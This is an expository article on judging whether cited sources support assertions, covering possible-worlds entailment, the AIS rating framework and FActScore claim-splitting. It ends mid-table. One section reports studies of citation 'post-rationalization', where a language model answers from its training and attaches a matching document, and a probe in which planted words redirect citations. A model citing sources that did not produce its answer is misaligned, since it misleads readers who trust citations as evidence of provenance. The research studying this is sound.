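# Judging what an assertion says and whether a source supports it: evidence logics and attribution evaluation

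## What it takes for a source to support an assertion

An assertion is an utterance that presents something as true. Attribution means backing assertions with identified sources, such as documents, passages, tables or records, that a reader can look up. Examples include a footnote in a history book and the numbered link a chatbot places after a sentence. Two groups of researchers study whether sources support assertions. Researchers in attribution evaluation measure how often the sources that language models cite support the text they are cited for. Logicians have built formal systems for reasoning from evidence, including conflicting evidence, mostly without chatbots in mind.

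Language models produce cited text faster than anyone checks it, which has made the matter pressing. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, put 30 questions to nine conversational systems in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references, with ChatGPT averaging 9.5 per answer. They also asked 12 students to use the systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. Even so, the rates of hovering over or clicking on references stayed below 25% for every system. That sample is tiny, but a much larger study also found low click rates. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. On result pages with an AI Overview, the machine-written summary above Google's links, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. The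 true rate may be a little higher, because the count covers only the first three sources of each summary. Professionals are not obviously more careful, since 23 of 30 peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026) admitted that they do not check references thoroughly.

One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described often following the links when the task was consequential. That is compatible with the 1%, since most searches aren't consequential, but these data don't show how many of the consequential ones people check.

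### One claim, four sources, four questions

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, work with a short exchange about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks for his first solo album and learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers that he was 25. In the original a single Wikipedia paragraph holds both of the dates that a checker needs. Suppose instead that the dates sit in separate documents and that a search turns up two more. The claim is "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released", and the sources are these:

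- Source 1 gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and nothing else.
- Source 2 gives November 1968 as the album's release date.
- Source 3 gives July 2006 as the release date, which is wrong. (Rashkin and colleagues use this false date in several of their sample dialogues.)
- Source 4 describes the album's cover.

No single source states the claim, but sources 1 and 2 together imply it. Every day of November 1968 falls between Harrison's 25th and 26th birthdays, so he was 25 whichever day it was. Source 3 contradicts source 2, and combined with the date of birth it would make him 63.

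Checking a citation raises four questions that are easy to confuse: what the claim is, whether the source supports it, whether the source is right, and whether the writer or model took the claim from that source.

Nobody can check whether a source supports "he was 25 years old" without first working out who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues have a checker rewrite the sentence so that readers can understand it without the conversation and it is true under the same conditions. They call the result an explicature, a term from linguistics. If the system had answered "it was 25", the rewriting would fail, because "it" does not fit a person and 25 could then be many things. No source could support that reply. Misreading an assertion can also lead a checker to look for the wrong evidence. In Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited*, a policeman tells a driver to wear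 his glasses. The driver answers, "I've got contacts," meaning lenses, and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. An eye examination would show whether what the driver meant was true, but it would be irrelevant to the claim the policeman heard.

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The sentence "*Wonderwall Music* came out in July 2006" is false, but source 3, which it cites, fully supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation if the cited document contains the error. Conversely, if a model cited source 4 for Harrison's age, the claim would be true but unsupported, even if everything in source 4 about the cover were accurate. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate the two questions. They test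 whether one could put "according to the source" in front of the claim, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. This separation is sensible for measurement, but it means that a model can score perfectly on support while repeating falsehoods.

The origin of a claim is the hardest of the four to see. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. It has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising the city's nightlife. If the model cites the first document, it may have drawn the answer from there. It may also have produced the answer from its training and then attached a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The text looks the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement,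 and it had a causal effect on the statement. Conversely, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of record-keeping in AI agents.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model five passages per question and had it end each sentence with one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the five passages.

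On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, citations followed the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases. On a set based on web pages, the rate was 2.9%. Three search agents, which other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Wallat and colleagues had found rates of up to 57% using an earlier form of the probe on a much larger model, but without the control condition that Khan and Bhuyan added. The probe measures how readily a citation follows matching words. One can plausibly infer from this that the model had ignored the Ledger article the first time, but the experiment does not show it directly.

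How much it matters where a model's answer came from depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can check the first document, however the model produced its answer. Wallat and colleagues worry more about law and medicine, where the documents are difficult enough that many readers will take the citation as a sign of how the model reached its answer, and trust it for that reason.

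### Assertion and content

The word "assertion" can mean the act of asserting or the thing asserted, and the logician Gottlob Frege insisted on keeping these apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives this example: "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." A speaker who says this asserts the whole conditional. The words "it is raining" have their ordinary meaning there, but the speaker has not asserted that it is raining and may have no opinion about whether it is.

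The same proposition can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another. Geach (1965) named this the Frege point in *Assertion* and argued that elementary reasoning depends on it. The inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q" works only if the "p" inside the conditional, which nobody has asserted, is the same proposition that the second premise asserts. In what follows, "claim" means a single proposition that an assertion, or a part of one, puts forward.

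A document might say, "If the album came out in July 2006, Harrison was already dead." This sentence contains the false date word for word, but its author has not vouched for it. A program that looks for matching words would still count it as support for the date. Geach observes that English has no regular sign of assertion, so a listener who misses the "if" will hear the rest as a statement of fact. In printed non-fiction, a sentence that stands by itself between full stops is probably meant as an assertion if its grammar allows that reading, but a reader who takes a clause out of its sentence loses that clue.

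One sentence can also make two assertions. On Geach's analysis, "A has pointed out that p" asserts both that A maintained p and that p is true. If a chatbot writes that a biographer pointed out that Harrison was 25, the biography can settle only whether the biographer maintained this. Speakers also convey things that they do not assert. "John works with real estate but likes fishing" suggests a contrast, though it is true under the same conditions as the version with "and". Because an explicature preserves only truth conditions, it omits such suggestions, so checking every claim in the sentence can miss a misleading "but".

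### Entailment in logic and in language processing

The obvious candidate for a definition of support is entailment. In logic, premises entail a conclusion when it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* illustrates this with an argument about university fees: if high fees mean that only the rich enrol, and we charge high fees, then only the rich will enrol. The conclusion follows whether or not anyone charges high fees. In the same way sources 1 and 3 entail that Harrison was 63 when the album came out, just as firmly as sources 1 and 2 entail that he was 25. (Both inferences take for granted that the documents concern the same man and the same album.)

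Researchers in language processing use "entailment" more loosely than logicians do. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a competition for systems that detect entailment, defines one text as entailing another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) compare this with logical entailment in *Defining Textual Entailment* and find that each can hold without the other.

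Readers infer from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France, but this does not follow by logic alone, because it depends on the fact that Paris is in France. Readers also infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. That sentence supports "some of the passengers died" under the looser definition, which counts what a reader would infer, but not under the strict one, which requires logical entailment. Measurements of citation quality will therefore differ depending on the definition used. Some conclusions are logically entailed even though no ordinary reader would infer them. For example, a set of axioms entails all of its theorems, including those whose proofs were major intellectual achievements.

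Korman and colleagues also criticize the looser definition itself. Readers of the garbled sentence "All your base are belong to us" will infer that its author is not a native speaker of English, but from the grammar rather than from anything the author asserted. Their own definition therefore requires that a typical reader *would be justified* in inferring the second proposition from the first. This matters for citations because a source should not count as supporting a claim just because many readers would wrongly infer the claim from it.

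Logical entailment differs most from what readers infer when the premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so they can't all be true while a conclusion is false, and they therefore entail every conclusion. Sources 2 and 3 together entail that Harrison was 25, that he was 63, and that El Paso is the capital of Texas, but no reader would infer any such thing. Korman and colleagues describe textual entailment as nonmonotonic, which means that adding text can take a conclusion away. A reader with sources 1 and 2 concludes that Harrison was 25, but a careful reader who also has source 3 will hold back. In standard logical entailment, whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

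### Claims as sets of possible worlds

Logicians often make these relations exact with possible worlds. A possible world, in the definition of Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, is a complete way the world could be or could have been. Stalnaker models a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true, and treats an assertion as a proposal to rule out the others. Four worlds are enough for the Harrison example:

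| World | Harrison's birth | Album's release | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 25 February 1943 | November 1968 | true | true | false | true (aged 25) |
| w2 | 25 February 1943 | July 2006 | true | false | true | false (aged 63) |
| w3 | 25 February 1940 | November 1968 | false | true | false | false (aged 28) |
| w4 | 25 February 1981 | July 2006 | false | false | true | true (aged 25) |

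S1, S2 and S3 are the sets of worlds in which the first three sources are true, and H is the set in which the claim is true. Here S1 = {w1, w2}, S2 = {w1, w3}, S3 = {w2, w4} and H = {w1, w4}. A source entails the claim when its set lies inside H. Neither source 1 nor source 2 entails the claim alone, because S1 contains w2 and S2 contains w3, and both worlds are outside H. Together the two sources do entail it, because the only world they share is w1 (S1 ∩ S2 = {w1}), which is in H.

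Sources 2 and 3 conflict because no world makes both release dates true, so S2 ∩ S3 = ∅. The empty set is a subset of every set, which is another way of saying that a contradiction entails everything. Source 3 alone does not contradict the claim, since in w4 Harrison was born in 1981 and was 25 in July 2006. It counts against the claim only together with the date of birth, because S1 ∩ S3 = {w2} lies outside H. A checker who compares the claim with one source at a time would miss both the support and the conflict. Source 4 splits each row of the table into a world where the cover matches the description and a world where it does not, which has no bearing on anybody's age.

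The model has a well-known weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* discusses under the heading of coarse-grained intensions. A necessary truth holds in every world, so all necessary truths are the same set of worlds, and "1968 minus 1943 is 25" is the same proposition as any theorem in mathematics. The subtraction that a reader must do to get from two dates to an age therefore doesn't appear in the table, where the two sources already contain the answer. This hardly matters for a subtraction, but a claim that follows from its source only by a long derivation still counts as entailed under the model, even if no reader could confirm it.

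## The "according to" test: Attributable to Identified Sources

In the possible-worlds model, a source can entail a claim that no reader could confirm. Rashkin and colleagues instead define support by what a reader would be willing to say. They introduced their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023. Researchers still start from it, as *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does in its account of citation evaluation. Most of the framework covers what a checker must settle before putting "according to the source" in front of a sentence.

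### From sentence to explicature

The simplest case is a *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret with no context except a time of interpretation, t. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" does not, because nothing identifies "he", and "George Harrison was 25 years old" does not, because it doesn't say when. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, and the definition includes t because of sentences like this one. Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so the sentence is true for someone reading it in 2021 and false for someone reading it in 2010.

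To back a standalone proposition s, a system supplies parts P of a larger body of material, such as two paragraphs from Wikipedia or a piece of a database. The proposition is attributable to P if and only if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The hearer may combine several parts and do arithmetic on them. Sources 1 and 2 in the Harrison example therefore support the claim only together, as the possible-worlds table also shows.

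Few replies in a conversation are standalone propositions, so the definition adds a linguistic context, which is the ordered sequence of earlier sentences, each marked as the user's or the system's. The linguistic context and t together form the context c. The explicature of a sentence x in c, written E(c, x), is a declarative sentence or question that has the truth conditions x had in c, but that a reader can interpret given only t. Strictly, E(c, x) is a set of paraphrases, but they all mean the same thing, so any one of them can represent the set. If the truth conditions of x are unclear even in context, x is uninterpretable and E(c, x) = NULL.

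Rashkin and colleagues illustrate this with replies to the question of how old Harrison was when the album was released:

| Sentence in the reply | Explicature | Can AIS hold? |
|---|---|---|
| "25 years old" | George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released | Yes |
| "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles" | *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles | Yes |
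| "the band was The Beatles" | NULL | No, because nothing identifies "the band" |
| "Have you heard that album?" | Have you heard the album *Wonderwall Music*? | No, because it is a question |

The full definition has four conditions. A sentence s in context c is AIS if and only if:

1. the system provides parts P along with s;
2. s is interpretable in c, so E(c, s) is not NULL;
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition;
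4. a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)", read at time t.

The question in the last row meets the second condition but fails the third. This is not a fault in the reply, since a plain question makes no claim to check. But "Have you heard the album Harrison made at 63?" presupposes a false claim, and Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

Context determines what the words in a sentence refer to, but it does not add earlier claims to the sentence under test. In the dialogues behind this table, the system has just said the release date was July 2006. The explicature of "25 years old" does not contain that date, so the reply passes against sources 1 and 2 even though the sentence before it would fail. A user who believes both sentences would conclude that Harrison was born around 1981, as in world w4.

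### Two stages of rating

Raters do not need to learn this notation. Under the guidelines, they first identify what information the response gives, then judge whether it accurately represents the source. The guidelines convey the idea of an explicature through paraphrases. For example, if a user asks which network *Days of Our Lives* is on and the system answers "NBC", the information is that *Days of Our Lives* is on NBC. For the second step, the guidelines add a rule of thumb from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, which is to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation.

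Raters judge each output using two screens. The first shows the output and any preceding conversation, but not the source, and the rater decides whether all of the information is interpretable. The rater goes on to the second screen only if the answer is yes. That screen shows the source, and the rater decides whether it fully supports everything in the output.

Rashkin and colleagues hide the source because people are cooperative listeners who fill in what the speaker of a vague sentence probably meant. They describe hiding it as crucial for keeping raters strict, since seeing the source makes the gaps easy to fill. For example, one summary in the guidelines begins "seismologists put the magnitude at 7.9" without naming an earthquake. A rater who could see the article would know at once that this refers to the Kathmandu earthquake, and might not notice that someone reading only the summary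 couldn't tell.

They also tried leaving out the interpretability question, with a new group of untrained raters and 200 news summaries. On the 50 summaries that experts had also rated, this made no significant difference to how often the raters' majority matched the experts, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This suggests that the first stage affects the final scores less than its place in the framework implies. The experiment doesn't test the effect of hiding the source, because no variant showed it during the first stage.

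Raters can also flag and skip an item, for example when the text is garbled or when judging the source would take expert knowledge. One flagged item cites a table of enzyme reactions. Skipping such items is fair to the raters, but it excludes from the scores some of the technical material that worried Wallat and colleagues, where readers are least able to check a citation.

### What the raters found

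Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the outputs. They were native speakers of Indian English without training in linguistics. In a pilot, they justified every decision in writing. Five of them judged each item, and the majority decided. The outputs came from four datasets: QReCC, in which a system answers questions in a conversation from a retrieved passage; Wizard of Wikipedia, chat based on a sentence from Wikipedia; CNN/DailyMail, summaries of news articles; and ToTTo, captions for highlighted cells in a table. The annotators rated 200 examples per system. They also rated the "references", the human-written texts that the datasets supply as model answers.

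The systems are several generations old, and their scores are now useful mainly as a check on the measure. In the selection below, "supported" is a percentage of the interpretable outputs only, as in the original tables. The last column is the product of the interpretable and supported percentages, which gives the percentage of all outputs that passed both stages.

| Dataset | Output | Interpretable | Supported | Both |
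|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | T5 small, not fine-tuned, with passage | 43.0 | 82.6 | 36 |
| QReCC | T5 small, fine-tuned, without passage | 57.8 | 25.2 | 15 |
| QReCC | T5 small, fine-tuned, with passage | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained to stay close to the source | 99.5 | 92.4 | 92 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 16 |
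| CNN/DailyMail | MatchSum (copies sentences) | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BigBird (writes new sentences) | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 47 |
| ToTTo | T5 base | 91.1 | 86.6 | 79 |
| ToTTo | Reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76 |

The measure ranks systems as expected in the obvious cases. A model that never sees the passage scores far below one that does, and a system that copies sentences scores above one that writes its own. The first row shows that the support score can mislead when quoted by itself. T5 without fine-tuning scores 82.6, close to the fine-tuned version's 87.9, but raters could not make sense of more than half of its replies.

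A low AIS score means that a text contains something its assigned source does not support, though the text may still be true. The human references score low because their writers added such information. The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia chats were free to add their own experiences, and one of them answers a question about Kentucky with "my parents are from kentucky!" A CNN/DailyMail reference mentions that the football club Blackpool are bottom of their division, which the article never states, probably because the article's author expected sports readers to know.

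Agreement among the raters was moderate to high. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.69 (CNN/DailyMail news summaries) to 0.79 (Wizard of Wikipedia) for judgments of support. Agreement on interpretability varied more, from 0.46 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.91 on QReCC.

Two of the framework's authors then rated 50 items each from CNN/DailyMail and QReCC as experts. The raters' alpha against the experts was 0.61 and 0.54 on support. It was −0.04, no better than chance, on the interpretability of news summaries, because the experts rejected vague summaries that the raters accepted. Rashkin and colleagues reply that the first stage is only a filter, so the raters can be inclusive, and that the two groups mostly agreed about support. That is a good answer if the filter exists to remove gibberish, but it is less convincing if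 the first stage is supposed to establish what the claim is, since the raters went on to judge support for summaries whose meaning the experts found unclear.

More detailed instructions might help. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists used a detailed taxonomy to look for ambiguities in summary sentences, and two experts made the final decisions. Agreement was about 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. However, these linguists could see the document, which AIS avoids.

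Even experienced raters needed almost four and a half minutes per news summary, mostly to read the article, which is why automatic versions of the test are appealing. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that some of these versions underestimate the error rate that people find, while others overestimate it.

### Accurate but misleading

An explicature leaves out whatever a sentence merely suggests, so the reply "He was *only* 25" would pass against sources 1 and 2, even though it implies that 25 was remarkably young. The study's instructions are stricter than the definition of an explicature on this point, because they count an output as "not fully attributable" if it misrepresents the source through misleading wording or omits important context in a way that misrepresents it.

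One way to reconcile them is to put the extra strictness into the fourth condition. A hearer might refuse to say "according to P" of a slanted report even when every word in it is true, much as NPR's rule depends on whether the source would agree. But then AIS measures more than truth-conditional support, and how much more depends on the hearer. Rashkin and colleagues address one form of the problem by having raters judge a whole summary at once, because two passages that are each attributable can together convey something false, for instance when events appear in the wrong order.

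Such combinations are common even in summaries that only copy. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 systems that extract sentences or parts of sentences. People who checked the summaries found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. Many were pronouns that had lost their referents, which the first stage of AIS ought to catch. One summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although in the article the climbers died trying to reach the top of Everest. A further 4.9% of the summaries misled readers without any such grammatical fault. MatchSum, which scored 99.4% in the AIS study, was among the 16 systems. The 4.9% is an average over all of them and the sample of articles was different, so this doesn't prove that the AIS raters missed anything. But a near-perfect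 AIS score for a system that copies doesn't show that its summaries are fair.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) deliberately produced misleading reports in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a language model split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell them as a smooth story in the new order. In their example, a man's violence comes before a break-up, but the rearranged version makes it look like a reaction to the woman going out with someone else. The best automatic evaluator they tried, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 at telling faithful summaries from rearranged ones, where guessing scores 50. Methods that check sentences or facts one at a time all scored below 57. Stronger models would presumably beat 64.2, but they wouldn't fix a method that checks each fact in isolation, because no single fact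 is wrong. The decision to rate whole outputs therefore looks right here.

Omissions are harder still to detect, because missing information leaves no words to inspect. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) therefore replace one fact in the source with alternatives of the same type, keep the summary fixed, and measure how much the summary's probability under a language model changes. The probability should change more when the summary covers the fact than when it omits it. They tested this on 80 matched pairs of summaries, and warn that the signal depends on wording as well as meaning.

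Every summary leaves things out, so it is not obvious that a checker should penalize omissions. Unlike AIS, the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent even if it omits details. Part of the disagreement disappears when omissions that change the claim are separated from those that don't. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites a finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that language models often drop the limits on a result and overgeneralize when they summarize scientific studies. If a study found that a drug helped men over 60 and the summary states that it helps patients, the summary makes a broader claim with different truth conditions, which already fails the plain definition of AIS. The extra rule about context is needed only when the remaining claim matches the source exactly but still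 misleads readers, and in those cases raters have little guidance beyond the word "important".

### Whose reading counts

The generic hearer is an idealization. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim means the cinema versions. Raters also differ in how strict they are. One system answered a question about Ann Veneman's awards from a passage that calls her only "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the answer because they could not be sure the passage was about the same person.

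In the earlier version of their article, Rashkin and colleagues say such differences are to some extent inherent in human judgment. They tell raters to apply the test strictly, without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys. Taken literally, that instruction could rule out even the Harrison example, where they admit that a reader needs common sense to connect "his album" with George. In the journal version, they are more relaxed about disagreement. They note that journalists and judges legitimately disagree too, and say that whoever uses AIS must decide where to draw the line. They also suggest separating items on which all five raters agree from those that divide them.

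Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that guidelines of this kind often fail to specify how much outside knowledge a rater may use. In their example, an article states that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary describes this as winning the Masters golf tournament. Raters who follow golf will accept the summary, but others will not. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent". A sentence s is Out-Dependent when the document D does not entail it, but D combined with world knowledge E does (D ⊭ s but E ∪ D ⊨ s). About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences they annotated were Out-Dependent.

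The new label makes a hidden disagreement countable, but it required more work because annotators had to find a reliable web page for every such sentence. The boundary is still not sharp, because Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E, and one could argue that "wearing the green jacket" *means* winning the Masters in the language of golf reporters.

### One unsupported detail

In one example from the guidelines, the source states that the New York subway opened in 1904. The response "the subway was first opened in late 1904" fails because nothing in the source supports "late". Rashkin and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an output isn't attributable as a whole if any part of it isn't, and that a yes-or-no question is simpler for raters. They concede that some uses call for finer measures.

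Long answers are the most likely to fail under this rule. If a response makes ten claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the whole response passes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A response with one unsupported claim gets the same score as one that is entirely made up. Rashkin and colleagues tried rating sentence by sentence, which raised the average time from 204 to 258 seconds per summary without significantly changing agreement with the experts. Later work often relaxes the rule. *LAQuer* (2025) applies AIS to single facts, each rewritten to stand alone, and averages the results. The instructions in *Where did you get that?* (2025) go further and count a source sentence as support if it backs "some or all" of the information.

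People may relax the strict rule even when they haven't been told they can. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful as wholes. They had five language models judge each sentence separately. If the annotators had followed the strict rule, their labels should track the worst sentence in each summary more closely than the average sentence, provided that the models' error rate is low enough, which a manual check supported. On two of the collections, the labels tracked the average more closely with all five models, and on the other two they did so with three of the five. The team then looked at summaries that annotators had labelled faithful even though all five models judged the same sentence unfaithful. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful to the source.

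None of this is AIS data, and the Hyderabad raters were trained and explicitly told to check everything. But they agreed least about support on the news summaries, the longest outputs, and a rater who forgives one bad sentence in four would score a system higher than the definition allows.

### Sources that are wrong

By design, AIS does not measure whether a source is true, so the reply "he was 63" passes given sources 1 and 3, and "he was 25" fails. Rashkin and colleagues therefore call checking against a known source necessary but not sufficient for ensuring quality.

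If a system cites sources 1, 2 and 3 together, the definition does not make clear whether a generic hearer would say that, according to these documents, Harrison was 25. The four conditions treat P as a whole and include no rule for parts that disagree. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset by removing documents that contradict themselves. Their entailment-based definition all but required this, because a contradictory document would have supported every sentence in every summary.

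## Splitting a long answer into claims: FActScore and its successors

Under AIS, one unsupported detail makes a whole answer fail. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives partial credit by splitting the answer into claims and counting how many are supported. Min, Krishna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict describes these mixed sentences poorly. The score, however, depends on how a person or program splits the answer into claims.

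### From text to score

FActScore has three steps:

1. Split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. (Many of them are false, so "claims" is the better word.)
2. Check each claim against a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Report the share of claims that the source supports.

For a response y, let A be the list of its claims and C the knowledge source. The score of the response is

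f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every claim a in A,

where the bracket counts 1 if C supports a and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers, so refusals don't count. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the contents of C neither conflict nor overlap. An open-source successor, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps all three assumptions.

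An answer might include the sentence "Harrison, a member of the Beatles, was 25 when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968." Its source might give his date of birth and the release date and describe the album as his first, but never mention the Beatles.

| Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Harrison was a member of the Beatles | No |
| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released | Yes |
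| *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album | Yes |
| *Wonderwall Music* was released in November 1968 | Yes |

The sentence scores 0 if it is judged as a whole and 3/4 if it is split into claims. If the program that splits it also lists "*Wonderwall Music* is an album", the score rises to 4/5, although the sentence hasn't changed. The claims also depend on one another. If the source gave July 2006 as the release date, the claims about the date and the age would both fail, so a single disagreement would lower the score from 3/4 to 1/4.

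### The study of 2023

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems to write a biography of each. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography, and others checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

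These systems are long obsolete, but the breakdown of their scores is still useful. The score treats irrelevant claims like unsupported ones, and more than half of the points PerplexityAI lost were for claims that annotators had labelled irrelevant. Often it had copied these from search results that had little to do with the person. With irrelevant claims excluded, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%.

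The label "not supported" covers different kinds of failure. In a sample of 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, 13 were contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another 7 were things Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as a film role. PerplexityAI's citations were almost no help in telling supported sentences from unsupported ones, since 36.0% of the supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

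### Scores that move with the split

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, used six methods to split the same machine-written biographies into claims. The FActScores changed with the method, so they are comparable only when the same method produced the claims. The average number of claims per biography, counting only those that the original sentences contained, ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 across methods. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

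Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most claims faithful to the original, because small claims make it easier to locate an error. But splitting has no clear stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence contains one claim about each state, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". They leave claim size out of their criteria both for this reason and because earlier work had not found that smaller claims reliably improve fact-checking.

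The same weakness lets a model raise its score by writing obvious things. *Core* (2024) shows that these measures often give high scores to trivial or repetitive text, and offers a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) addresses the related problem that an error in the central fact lowers the score no more than an error in a minor detail. One of its proposals is to weight claims by importance, though it acknowledges that it isn't clear where the weights should come from.

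FActScore does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. Every claim in it could be supported. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score, which at least shows when a model scores well by writing little.

### Claims that can stand alone

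Splitting an answer into claims separates a sentence like "He was 25 when it came out" from the text that shows who "he" is and what "it" refers to. Rewriting the sentence so that it makes sense on its own has the same aim as an explicature. Choi and colleagues described this kind of rewriting in 2021 and called it decontextualization.

Language models now handle routine splitting well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader could not understand without the surrounding text. For *VetScore* (2026), a measure for veterinary answers, a manual check found problems in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across the sample.

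Replacing a pronoun with a name does not always make clear who a claim is about. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, it can be judged as supported by a document about a different Ann Jansson. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her, but a document would then have to confirm those details too, and few will.

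Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts", which satisfy two criteria. *Decontextuality* requires the rewritten claim to have the same truth conditions on its own as the original had in context. *Minimality* requires choosing, among the rewritings that achieve this, the one that the largest number of documents would fully support. If a program wrote "George Harrison of the Beatles" in every claim in the Harrison example, a strict checker would reject all four claims because the source never mentions the Beatles, and the score would drop from 3/4 to 0.

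They tested the idea on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a document about the right person. They also judged 25 of the claims by hand for length and clarity. SAFE, listed in the table, is a fact-checking system that builds on FActScore's splitting prompt.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts (%) | Minimal (%) | Too much added (%) | Still ambiguous (%) |
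|---|---|---|---|---|
| As split, not rewritten | 68.7 | – | – | – |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2 | 16 | 56 | 28 |
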